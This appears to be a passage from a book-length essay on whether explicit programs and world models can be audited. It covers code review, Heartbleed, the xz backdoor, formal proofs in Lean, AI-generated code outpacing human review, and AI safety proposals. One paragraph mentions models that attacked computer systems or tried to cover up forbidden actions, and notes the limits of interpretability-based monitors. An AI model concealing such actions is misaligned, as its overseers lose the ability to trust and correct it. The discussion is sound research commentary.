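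Even so, developers spend most of their time working out what existing code does. Xia and colleagues observed 78 professionals at two Chinese companies for 3,148 working hours and reported in 2018 that they spent about 58% of their time understanding programs. *Source Code Comprehension* (2023), which describes this study, cites another in which developers spent 70% of their time understanding code and only 5% editing it. In a third study, professionals trusted the code more than its documentation and preferred ordinary text editors to tools designed for understanding programs.

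Researchers don't agree on how to measure whether someone has understood a program. *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (2026) compares 14 common measures with experts' judgment. Questions about what a program does with a given input, which is the prediction test, matched that judgment best. People's own ratings and written summaries matched it only weakly. Feeling that a program is clear is therefore poor evidence that someone can predict what it will do.

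### What reviewers miss

In many projects, a second developer has to review each change before it becomes part of the program. *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014) analyses 267,046 review requests from ten open-source projects and identifies 413 changes with security faults. Review catches some common kinds of fault, but such a count leaves out the faults that nobody noticed.

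Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, avoided this problem by using code with known faults. They hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven confirmed vulnerabilities, some of them planted. The developers found 2.33 on average, and nobody found all seven. More experienced developers did not do reliably better, and those who reported more real faults also tended to report more false ones. The task was easier than most reviews because the program was small and the developers knew they were looking for security faults. But they worked alone, and a group would have found more because different people missed different faults.

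Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) studied Chromium OS, a Google operating system whose developers must review every change. They compared 516 reviews in which reviewers caught a security fault with 374 in which reviewers missed one. Reviewers were more likely to miss a fault if the change affected many directories, which required them to keep several parts of the system in mind.

The best-known fault that a reviewer missed is probably Heartbleed. It was in OpenSSL, a library of code that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. At the end of 2011, its developers accepted a change that let one computer check whether another was still connected. The first computer sends a short message along with its length, and the second sends the message back. The new code did not check that the stated length was correct. If somebody sent a five-letter word and gave its length as 40,000, the server returned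 the word and then almost 40,000 characters of whatever was next to it in memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys.

OpenSSL released this code in March 2012. In April 2014, researchers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found the fault. By then it affected about 17% of secure web servers, according to the internet company Netcraft. The repair took only a few lines. As with Cyc's melted statue, finding the error meant noticing that something was missing. Very few people were looking, because OpenSSL had only one full-time developer despite its enormous number of users.

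### A hidden backdoor and a denied fault

Reviewers mostly look for honest mistakes. In March 2024, a developer discovered that someone using the name Jia Tan had deliberately put a backdoor into xz, a set of data compression tools that most Linux systems include. Jia Tan had done useful work on xz for more than two years and had become one of its maintainers. Anyone could read the source code, but Jia Tan had disguised the harmful part as test data. The packaged release also contained a piece that the backdoor needed and that was missing from the public repository, where people would normally read the code.

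Andres Freund, the Microsoft developer who found the backdoor, was investigating why remote logins on a test machine took about half a second too long, not reviewing xz. The backdoor had reached only a few versions of Linux, most of them experimental. Once Freund had found it, public access was very useful, because people all over the world could examine the files and work out what Jia Tan had done.

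The people harmed by faults in Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu built for British post offices, could not inspect its code. From 1999, Horizon sometimes reported that cash was missing when it wasn't. In one fault, named after the Scottish village of Dalmellington, a screen froze while someone was recording a delivery of £8,000, and every further press of Enter recorded the delivery again. After three extra presses, the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

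The Post Office insisted that Horizon was reliable and demanded the missing money from the sub-postmasters who ran the branches. Courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting and similar offences, mostly in cases the Post Office brought itself. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and the defendants had no access to that evidence.

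In December 2019, after a group of sub-postmasters sued, the High Court found that Horizon had contained many faults and that the older version was not remotely robust. Much of the evidence came from Fujitsu's records of known errors, which the Post Office had resisted handing over. Fujitsu's engineers had been tracing and repairing faults for years, so people with access to Horizon could at least partly debug it. Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions in 2024.

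### Finding a fault without reading everything

Developers seldom rely on reading alone. Because source code is explicit, other programs can run parts of it, check it and compare its versions.

A test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. Developers keep their tests and repeat them after each change, as Jack Myers did with INTERNIST-1's stored cases. Unlike his, their tests run automatically, often many times a day. Tests cover only the inputs somebody chose. A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and trying them all would take 585 years at a billion tests a second.

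A type checker covers every input, but only for certain kinds of error. If one value is declared as a price and another as a date, the checker can reject any line that adds them, but it can't check whether the price is right.

Developers can use version history to find the cause of a fault by a method called bisection. Suppose a program worked in January but fails in June, after 16,000 changes. A developer tests the version halfway between. If it works, the fault appeared later, and if it fails, the fault appeared earlier. Each further test halves the remaining changes again, so at most 14 tests will find the change that made the program fail, since 2¹⁴ is 16,384. The developer then has perhaps a few dozen lines to read, together with their author's explanation, and doesn't need to understand the rest of the program. But bisection requires a test that reliably reproduces the fault, and the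 change it finds may be a harmless one that exposed an older mistake.

Static analysis looks for suspicious patterns in code without running it. For example, it can search for places where a number from an outside computer determines how much memory to copy, with no check in between. Heartbleed was a bug of this kind, but Coverity, a commercial analyser, had not detected it because the number passed through too many steps for Coverity to trace it to an outside source. Within days of the news, Coverity's developers added a rule that treated numbers as suspect if the program had rearranged their bytes, which programs often do with data from a network, and Coverity then found Heartbleed. An analyser can apply a rule to millions of lines of code, but usually someone has to think of the rule first.

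### Proving what a program does

A proof can cover every input and rule out a much wider range of errors than testing can. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a proof that seL4, a small operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C code, always does only what its formal specification allows. Testing had already found 16 defects, and the proof uncovered another 144.

*We have proof automation now* (Langley, 2026) cites the kernel project's finding that its engineers spent about ten times as long on the proof as on designing and writing the kernel. The proof has more than 20 lines for every line of C. At that ratio, a proof for Linux would need over 800 million lines.

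A person can learn what seL4 does by reading the specification instead of the code and the proof. But the specification is still about 4,900 lines long, more than half the length of the code. The original proof also assumed that the hardware and the compiler, which translates C into machine instructions, worked correctly.

CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France, has a proof that justifies the second assumption for the programs it compiles. Suppose it translates a source program S into machine code C, and S does nothing that the C language leaves undefined. Then

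$$\text{behaviours}(C)\subseteq\text{behaviours}(S)$$

In words, the machine code can do only what the source program allows.

Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested this claim in 2011 with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the results, and looked for disagreements. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown faults, and every compiler they tried had some. The few they found in CompCert were in parts that the proof did not cover. After those were fixed, Csmith ran on CompCert for about six years of processor time without finding a wrong translation. This is strong evidence that an explicit system can pass an audit, because the tests were independent of the proof and found many faults in other compilers.

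Some companies reduce the work by combining proofs with tests. Amazon does this for Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. According to the website of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, Amazon proves security properties of a model of Cedar, then tests the real program against the model. The proof covers every input to the model, but only tests check that the program people use matches the model.

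Any such proof covers only what is in the specification. A proof could have ruled out the Dalmellington fault in Horizon only if someone had thought to specify that pressing Enter several times must record a delivery just once.

### Seventeen million lines of Lean

In mathematics, the specification is often much shorter than the proof. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. If s is a complex number other than 1, the hypothesis is that

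$$\zeta(s)=0\ \text{ and }\ s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\}\quad\Rightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12$$

In words, apart from the negative even numbers, every point where the function is zero has real part one half.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, with no written paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions had exceeded 250,000 pages.

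A proof in Lean is a collection of definitions and theorems, each of which uses only earlier ones. A fairly small program called the kernel checks every step. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, for these reasons:

- The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had examined it there. Alpöge could not have adjusted it to suit the proof.
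- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got identical files.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the final theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Lean's kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check. The main theorems depended on 1,484,729 definitions, theorems and other items. A person reading one a minute, full time, would need more than 12 years to read them all. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that Nanoda, an independent checker, accepted the full proof in less than 28 minutes.

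On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. It passed all of Rubinstein's checks the next day, so much of the original's length was evidently unnecessary. The shortest text is not the easiest to read, though, and the group also made a "readable edition" about four times as long.

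### What a person still has to read

Nobody has to read 17 million lines to trust the result, but somebody does have to read the statement. In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example of how this can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem might appear in Lean in this form:

$$\forall a,b,c,n\in\mathbb N:\quad n\ge3\ \Rightarrow\ a^n+b^n\ne c^n$$

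The statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as well-formed, although nobody could prove it. The opposite mistake, adding a condition that no numbers satisfy, is more dangerous because it makes the statement true and easy to prove, but useless.

The reader also has to check the definitions behind the statement. For the Riemann hypothesis, these were in Mathlib, but stating the Hodge conjecture takes over 10,000 further lines of code. Sometimes the code proves something other than what readers expect. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of which came with Lean code, by Buzzard's count. In about 38 of these, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that Lean had checked the code might have assumed it did.

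A written proof and its Lean version can also differ. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, did not correspond to the written one. SRI's hand-written chemistry explanations had the same weakness.

Axioms are statements that Lean accepts without proof. A dishonest or careless author could add the desired theorem as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and for the Riemann hypothesis it listed only the three standard ones.

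Finally, the checker has to be right. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that AI agents had been very effective at finding faults in Lean's kernel. Lean now comes with four additional checkers. One of them, con-leche, has a proof that any collection of theorems it accepts is consistent, provided that set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the checker and this proof under close human supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. Relying on con-leche alone would be circular, but independent checkers are unlikely to share the same fault. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib, about 2.5 million lines, in around 100 seconds.

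### Certain but not yet understood

Together, these checks amount to an audit of an infinite number of cases, and none of the knowledge bases has passed such an audit. The checks don't explain why the theorem is true. A day after the certification, KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) noted that nobody had yet understood the proof. Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) ranked three new results by how far people had "digested" them and put this one last. The most digested result had both a Lean version and a proof that people could read.

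Understanding the method would let mathematicians predict which other problems it can solve and where it will fail. Rubinstein started on a readable account within a day, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The second draft, at 265 pages, derived the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduced that inequality to 13 further statements, none of which it fully proved. The outline progressed quickly, and it may be more useful to a mathematician than any of the 17 million lines.

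Groups describe symmetry, and finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of these blocks. About 100 mathematicians proved that it was complete, in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that translated the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

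The work exposed errors in the published articles. Most were small, such as misprints, wrong entries in tables and missing conditions, but 34 departures from the published proof were more noteworthy. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) reports that Axiom's team found another way to prove it.

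Expert readers had overlooked real errors for decades, yet the classification was right. The mathematicians may have understood the subject well enough that their conclusions did not depend on every line. They may also have been lucky. Either way, people can understand the whole well even when some of the parts are wrong. With the Riemann hypothesis, they had correct parts before they had any understanding of the whole.

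The Lean version still needs experts. Its final statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of 26 exceptional groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these groups' definitions carefully. The Xena Project post argues that the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom could prove it. If a definition had accidentally left out a group, the list would have been incomplete and the theorem false. This argument works less well for a mistake that made the list too long, because that could weaken the theorem without making it false.

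Some enthusiasts now want to translate all of mathematics into Lean as quickly as possible, and de Moura has seen proposals for libraries of more than a billion lines. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports the aim but warns that a rushed effort would probably do lasting damage.

### AI models that look for old faults

AI models can read far more code than people can, and in 2026 they found flaws that people had overlooked for decades. The security company AISLE used its AI system to find all 12 of the vulnerabilities that OpenSSL fixed in January. One was in code older than OpenSSL, which dates from 1998. In March, Anthropic and Mozilla reported that Claude had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them serious.

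In April, Anthropic reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found a 27-year-old fault in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found a 16-year-old fault in FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code in FFmpeg five million times without detecting the problem.

Models can also find errors in written proofs. On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. Within about eight hours, several people had used AI models to identify problems in it.

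These successes support the case for explicit systems, because a model may be able to read thoroughly a text that is too long for any person to finish. People can also check the faults it finds, since a good report includes an input that makes the program fail, and anybody can run it. But when a model reports no faults, people have no such test to run, so they can't tell how many faults remain, as with SNOMED CT.

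Checking also takes time. In January 2026, the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool built into a vast number of devices, stopped paying rewards for bug reports because they had received too many false ones, many written with AI.

### Code that arrives faster than people can review it

AI also writes much of the new code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined a software company that set out in June 2025 to double the number of changes each engineer completed. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its changes as written by AI.

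| | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a change | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes that a person reviewed with written comments | About 39% | About 21% |
| Changes that an AI system reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |

The number of changes tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each had about twice as much to review. Most of the extra reviews were approvals without a comment. The reviewers probably read less carefully, although this doesn't prove it.

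The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and neither did the number of repairs soon afterwards. This is mildly reassuring, but developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem. By this measure, the change that introduced the Heartbleed bug would have counted as a success for two years. He and colleagues also regard the company as an unusually favourable case, because it gave its developers unlimited access to AI tools.

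*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. When a change showed no sign of AI use, someone other than its author reviewed it about 80% of the time. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes that did show signs of AI use, but the gap disappeared after adjusting for how much each contributor had submitted. The difference may therefore have depended more on who submitted the changes than on AI. Among what the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate was below 30%, down from about 50% in early 2024, before tools that write whole changes were in use.

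Developers who write code with AI may also learn less about the program they are changing. Writing a change by hand usually forces a developer to work out how the surrounding code behaves. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) found that programmers changing an existing program got better results with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, but did not understand the program any better.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a dispute over what to do about this. Some developers see human review as the bottleneck that keeps companies from benefiting fully from AI. Others think people must remain responsible at every step. The software company StrongDM has told its AI agents that people must not review the code.

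Langley suggests using proofs to make unread code safer. If language models can write the proofs, people can leave those unread too and concentrate on the statement of what the program must do. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one line, and mathematicians have agreed on that statement for more than a century, but somebody would first have to write the statement for a payroll system or a web browser.

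## Would an AI's explicit world model be readable?

Some AI safety researchers want to prove that a whole AI system is safe, including in its effects outside the computer. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues (2024), proposes doing this with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI will meet the specification, provided the world model is right.

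Any error in the world model weakens the guarantee. Suppose a proof establishes that, according to the model, a plan has at most one chance in a million of causing an accident. If the model's probability for any event can be wrong by up to δ, then

$$P_{\text{true}}(\text{accident})\le P_{\text{model}}(\text{accident})+\delta\le 10^{-6}+\delta$$

If δ is one in a thousand, the real risk could be about a thousand times the figure in the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore rank world models by how much reason people have to trust them. An opaque simulator learned from data ranks low, and a causal model fully audited by human experts ranks much higher. The experts would not always have to audit a model of everything, since a model for running a power grid could leave out most of the world.

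The proposal follows a common engineering principle. People who need a secure program restrict how they write it, because proving an unrestricted program safe afterwards is much harder. In one famous puzzle, you start with a positive whole number and repeatedly halve it if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Anyone can follow the two rules, but mathematicians tried for decades to prove that every starting number eventually reaches 1. An engineer who has to guarantee that a program stops can avoid such problems by allowing only loops with a fixed number of repeats. Restrictions like this also limit what can be expressed. The logic of SNOMED CT, for example, is fast partly because it has no way to say "not".

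### A short program that learns a complicated world

Critics of neural networks, including the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, often object that these networks consist of "giant inscrutable matrices", or huge tables of numbers. In *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, Byrnes (2025) asks whether the source code of a readable alternative would include the fact that tyres are usually black. If it did, it would also have to cover tyres of other colours, black tyres covered in mud, and everything else in the world, until nobody could understand it. Byrnes cites Liu's obituary for Cyc as a warning of this. If the source code did not include such facts, it would have to define a learning algorithm that finds out about tyres by itself. That algorithm might be short and clear, but a short, clear algorithm also produced GPT-3, which is inscrutable.

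A learning algorithm can therefore be readable even if what it learns is not. In an intermediate case, the algorithm stores what it learns in a known format, as NELL did with triples and AnyBURL did with rules. People would then know where to look for what the AI had learned about tyres, even among a billion other entries.

Another suggestion is to leave the world model unreadable and make only the AI's goals explicit, because goals can be much shorter. But a goal such as "do not injure people" depends on what the AI counts as a person and as an injury, and that information is in the world model.

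In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023) argues that language models are hard to understand because of how much they represent, not because they are made of matrices. A model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 has to represent almost everything people write about, so 1a3orn expects any such model to be very hard to understand at first, whatever its format. Matrices may even be the easiest to understand of the formats known to work. In a more brain-like network, signals would arrive at different times, and in a physical device, just measuring the strength of each connection could be a huge task.

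The essay compares today's networks to Tycho Brahe's tables of astronomical observations, which could have looked hopeless until Kepler found his laws in them. But Kepler succeeded because the planets follow a few short laws, and there may be no similarly short set of laws for tyres, table manners and everything else people write about.

The experiments on link prediction come closest to testing 1a3orn's argument, because embeddings and AnyBURL learned from the same graphs. AnyBURL's rules were much easier to debug. After deleting a triple, an editor can list every AnyBURL prediction that used it, but has to retrain an embedding several times to find out what changed. The rules helped less with understanding the model as a whole, because rule learners often produce millions of them. AnyBURL was also less accurate than the embedding model ComplEx on all three graphs, so it may be easier to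 read partly because it learned less.

### What a label guarantees

In 2022 the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued that people overrate explicit models because of the words in them. Suppose a diagram has arrows from the season to rain and sprinkler use, from both of these to wet pavement, and from wet pavement to slippery pavement. The words make the diagram look easy to understand, but a program reasoning with it would do exactly the same calculations if they were all replaced with random strings. The same arrows could also describe how the season affects a person's exercise and bedroom temperature, how these affect their sleep, and how sleep affects their work the next day.

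For Wentworth, interpreting a model means finding out what its parts correspond to in the world, and a label does not establish this. People have to test whether a variable called "tree" tracks trees, just as they would test a neuron. Wentworth suggests that we may be lucky to have neural networks, because at least everybody can see that they don't understand these networks.

Several knowledge bases and rule systems have failed in this way. The figure Robodebt used for a person's income in a fortnight was often their income for a year divided by 26. The museum's "member of staff" included a dog, and SNOMED CT's "hand structure" included a single fingertip.

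Experiments with programmers have measured how much variable names help. In Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt (2017), 72 professional developers found defects in short pieces of code about 19% faster when the names were whole words than when they were single letters or abbreviations. Avidan and Feitelson (2017) gave nine professionals six short pieces of real software, either with the original names or with single letters. In three of the six, the original names made no significant difference, because some were so misleading that readers drew wrong conclusions from them. Nine people are too few to measure how common this is. The code in both studies was short enough to work out without names, which would not be true of a model with millions of variables.

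One reply to Wentworth is that people can inspect how the labels in a hand-built model are connected to the world. An engineer probably connects a variable called "season" to a calendar, and one called "sprinkler" to a sensor on the valve. Even a bad model can be easy to understand. If a hand-written tree detector looks for green pixels, anybody who reads it knows that it will miss bare trees in winter. The detector does well on the prediction test because its readers can say in advance when it will be wrong, though Wentworth would not call it interpretable, since its "tree" does not reliably correspond to trees.

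Wentworth accepts that the problem is much worse when a machine builds the model, but thinks this is the right case to consider. Nobody can write by hand a model that does everything a large neural network does, so an explicit model that matched one would also have to learn most of its structure from data. A program that creates a billion variables doesn't automatically give them names that people understand.

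The number of variables still matters. If a neural network needs 5,000 unlabelled parts for some task and a structured model needs five, the structured model is obviously easier to understand. If they need a quadrillion and a trillion, the ratio is the same, but reading even the smaller model at one part per second would take more than 31,000 years.

A language model could suggest the missing names, as such models already do for code deliberately made hard to read. But if it named a billion variables and got 99% of them right, ten million names would be wrong, and a wrong name can do more harm than no name at all.

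People have built large explicit models that work well, including game engines that simulate moving objects and programs that simulate epidemics. Probably no single person understands every part of such a model, but its developers can look up how it represents gravity or infection. But each model covers a limited subject, and people chose its variables.

### Whether compression makes a model clearer

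Ruthenis (2025), in *Research Agenda*, wants to build a readable world model without an agent that acts on it. People could then use the knowledge in it, for example to work out how to make other AI systems safe. Ruthenis expects understanding the model to be hard but familiar work, like learning a vast codebase and a new physics textbook together.

Ruthenis notes that people can hold only a few things in mind at once, yet they understand the body by dividing it into organs, tissues and cells. Each step is simple for somebody who has understood the steps before it. Ruthenis takes this as evidence that the world itself has such a structure and that a powerful enough compression program would find it, because the shortest description of a large dataset should state each regularity once and then reuse it.

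To keep the result readable, the program would measure length in a language that people know, such as Python. It could still invent new concepts, but it would have to define them in Python first. A neural network would be a long definition, because each of its numbers would add to the length. Ruthenis therefore expects the program to choose a chain of simple definitions that a person could follow.

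Earlier attempts to learn symbolic models mostly failed, which Ruthenis attributes to the difficulty of searching directly through symbolic structures. The proposal allows the program to use any search method, provided that its final output is symbolic. Ruthenis optimistically estimates that the whole project, including any engineering, would take three to five years, but had only preliminary ideas for one of its three main subproblems.

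In *Glass box learners want to be black box*, Wyeth (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from compression. A maximally compressed file looks like random noise, because any visible pattern would allow further compression. Wyeth therefore expects that even a short, elegant learning program would eventually make itself look like noise, and doubts that starting with an elegant program would make the result safer. Wyeth describes the argument as intuitive speculation with some mathematical support.

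Part of that support is a theorem that Shane Legg published in 2006. Let p be a program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones. Now write a second program that runs p and always produces the opposite digit:

$$x_{k+1}=1-p(x_1,\dots,x_k)$$

By construction, p gets every digit of this sequence wrong. Yet the second program is only slightly longer than p, because it consists of p and a few extra lines. Write K for the length of the shortest program that does a given job, and c for the length of the extra lines. Then

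$$K(x)\le K(p)+c$$

If p can learn every sequence with complexity up to n, this sequence must be more complex than n, so K(p) must be greater than n − c. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to a certain complexity must therefore be at least roughly that complex.

The theorem implies that a very capable predictor has to be large, but not that it has to be unreadable. A store of 30 million separate facts is also complex in the theorem's sense, even if each fact is a plain sentence.

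Compressing a text can make it clearer at first, but further compression can make it harder to read. Cyc's single rule about species was far easier to read than the hundred million statements it replaced. But programmers competing to write the shortest possible program, a game called code golf, produce code that is notoriously hard to follow. Ruthenis expects some of this difficulty in the world model and hopes that practical adjustments can reduce it. Similarly, the "readable edition" of the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is longer than the shortest version.

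Even a chain of simple definitions can be slow to read. In an experiment by Lage and colleagues, participants took longer when a concept had a separate definition. Readers who follow each definition still have to work out what the definitions imply together, as with the museum's rules, which were also simple.

Another weakness of the comparison with human thought is that people find it hard to write down what they know. Lenat estimated that eliciting and testing a single rule took about 80 minutes. Ruthenis acknowledges that people may reach parts of their own world model only through intuition, but considers that model symbolic enough for the argument.

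### When people can see how a model works

Many arguments for transparency assume that people who can see how a model works will predict its outputs better and notice when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested both assumptions in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), a series of online experiments with 3,800 participants. Their models estimated the prices of New York apartments as a weighted sum of either two or eight features. Some participants saw the features and their weights, while others saw only the features and the model's estimate.

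In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments. For each of 12 more, they guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. This supports the first assumption, at least for a very small model.

The second assumption did not hold. The test included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced much too high. Participants who saw the model's weights corrected this error less well than those who didn't. The researchers suspected that the extra information had distracted people from the strange number of bathrooms. In a later experiment, a message that pointed out the unusual features helped.

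These participants were not experts and spent only a short time on each apartment. Specialists auditing a world model would have more training and more reason to look for errors. But the experiment's model had at most eight weights, and displaying them still distracted participants from an obvious oddity. A tool that points out unusual cases may therefore help an auditor more than a complete view of the model, just as the chemistry professors might have preferred half a page of Cyc's reasoning to all 16 pages.

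### Neural networks as they are now

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to explain neural networks completely, by dividing them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announces that the team now focuses on work that can improve safety within about 18 months. A complete explanation has proved difficult, and the company needs answers sooner. Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people learn less from reading their output. Investigators also want to know what a model was "thinking" when it attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up something it was not allowed to do.

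According to Lindsey, translating a model's internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar change of direction a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Some researchers are more optimistic about detailed understanding. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire published a blog post arguing that researchers have been misreading the structure of neural networks. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, gives one of his examples. A neuron in an old image-recognition network responded to both cars and cats, which seemed a sign of hopeless complexity. Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape found in both.

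Chris Potts of Stanford called the post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's mechanisms. The label for the V-shaped neuron seemed wrong until somebody found a better one, but one neuron in a small, old network is very weak evidence about a modern language model.

Explanations of neural networks need testing for the same reason that labels do. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to reflect the people's emotions. Méloux and colleagues report that several popular interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which have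 learned nothing. They recommend comparing each explanation with explicit alternatives and measuring how uncertain it is.

Researchers can already edit some of what a network has learned. 1a3orn mentions an experiment that changed a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. But Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) found that such edits often fail to change related facts, like which country the tower is in. In a knowledge base, a complete inference engine applies a correction to everything that follows from it. This is an advantage of the explicit system, though it may also produce unwanted conclusions, such as that Bella needs a ticket.

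### From written knowledge to learned knowledge

People wrote or selected most of the knowledge in the systems described so far, and this helped readers in ways that a learned world model might not. The names came from people who shared a profession and a language, although even trained coders often chose different SNOMED CT codes for the same phrase. Myers could check a disease profile against medical journals, and Robodebt's critics could compare its arithmetic with a statute. Auditors of a learned model could check a concept called "tyre" against photographs of tyres, but they would have no such reference for a concept the model had invented.

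Other difficulties would remain because they do not depend on who wrote the knowledge. A million learned assertions form as many pairs as a million hand-written ones. One disease can still explain away another in a learned model that uses probabilities, and a model with a time limit may still fail to reach a conclusion that follows from its contents. Missing facts are just as hard to notice. Dalrymple and colleagues would leave much of the work of combining the parts to a verifier, as mathematicians now do with Lean. People would still have to read the specification and the world model, and the world model could be far longer than any specification in Lean.

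A learned model could also be easier to audit in some ways. A program could use the same format throughout, without the duplicate systems that catpolice described at Cycorp, and could test every learned assertion against new data. Other AI models could read the whole model and report any errors, but if they reported none, people would have no simple way to check that.

NELL is a useful precedent because it learned its assertions and people could read them. One assertion was that computer files are baked goods. If someone had deleted only that assertion, the pattern behind it would have produced more errors like it. People correcting a learned world model will often have to change what it learns from as well as the wrong assertion.

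If a world model's learning method is as sensitive to the random seed as RotatE's, Dalrymple's experts may have to start their audit again after each round of training. When SNOMED CT's editors change a definition, a program can list every link that changed, and reviewers can concentrate on those. But retraining RotatE, an embedding model, with a different seed changed more than half of its top ten answers on average. The rule learner AMIE produced the same rules every time.
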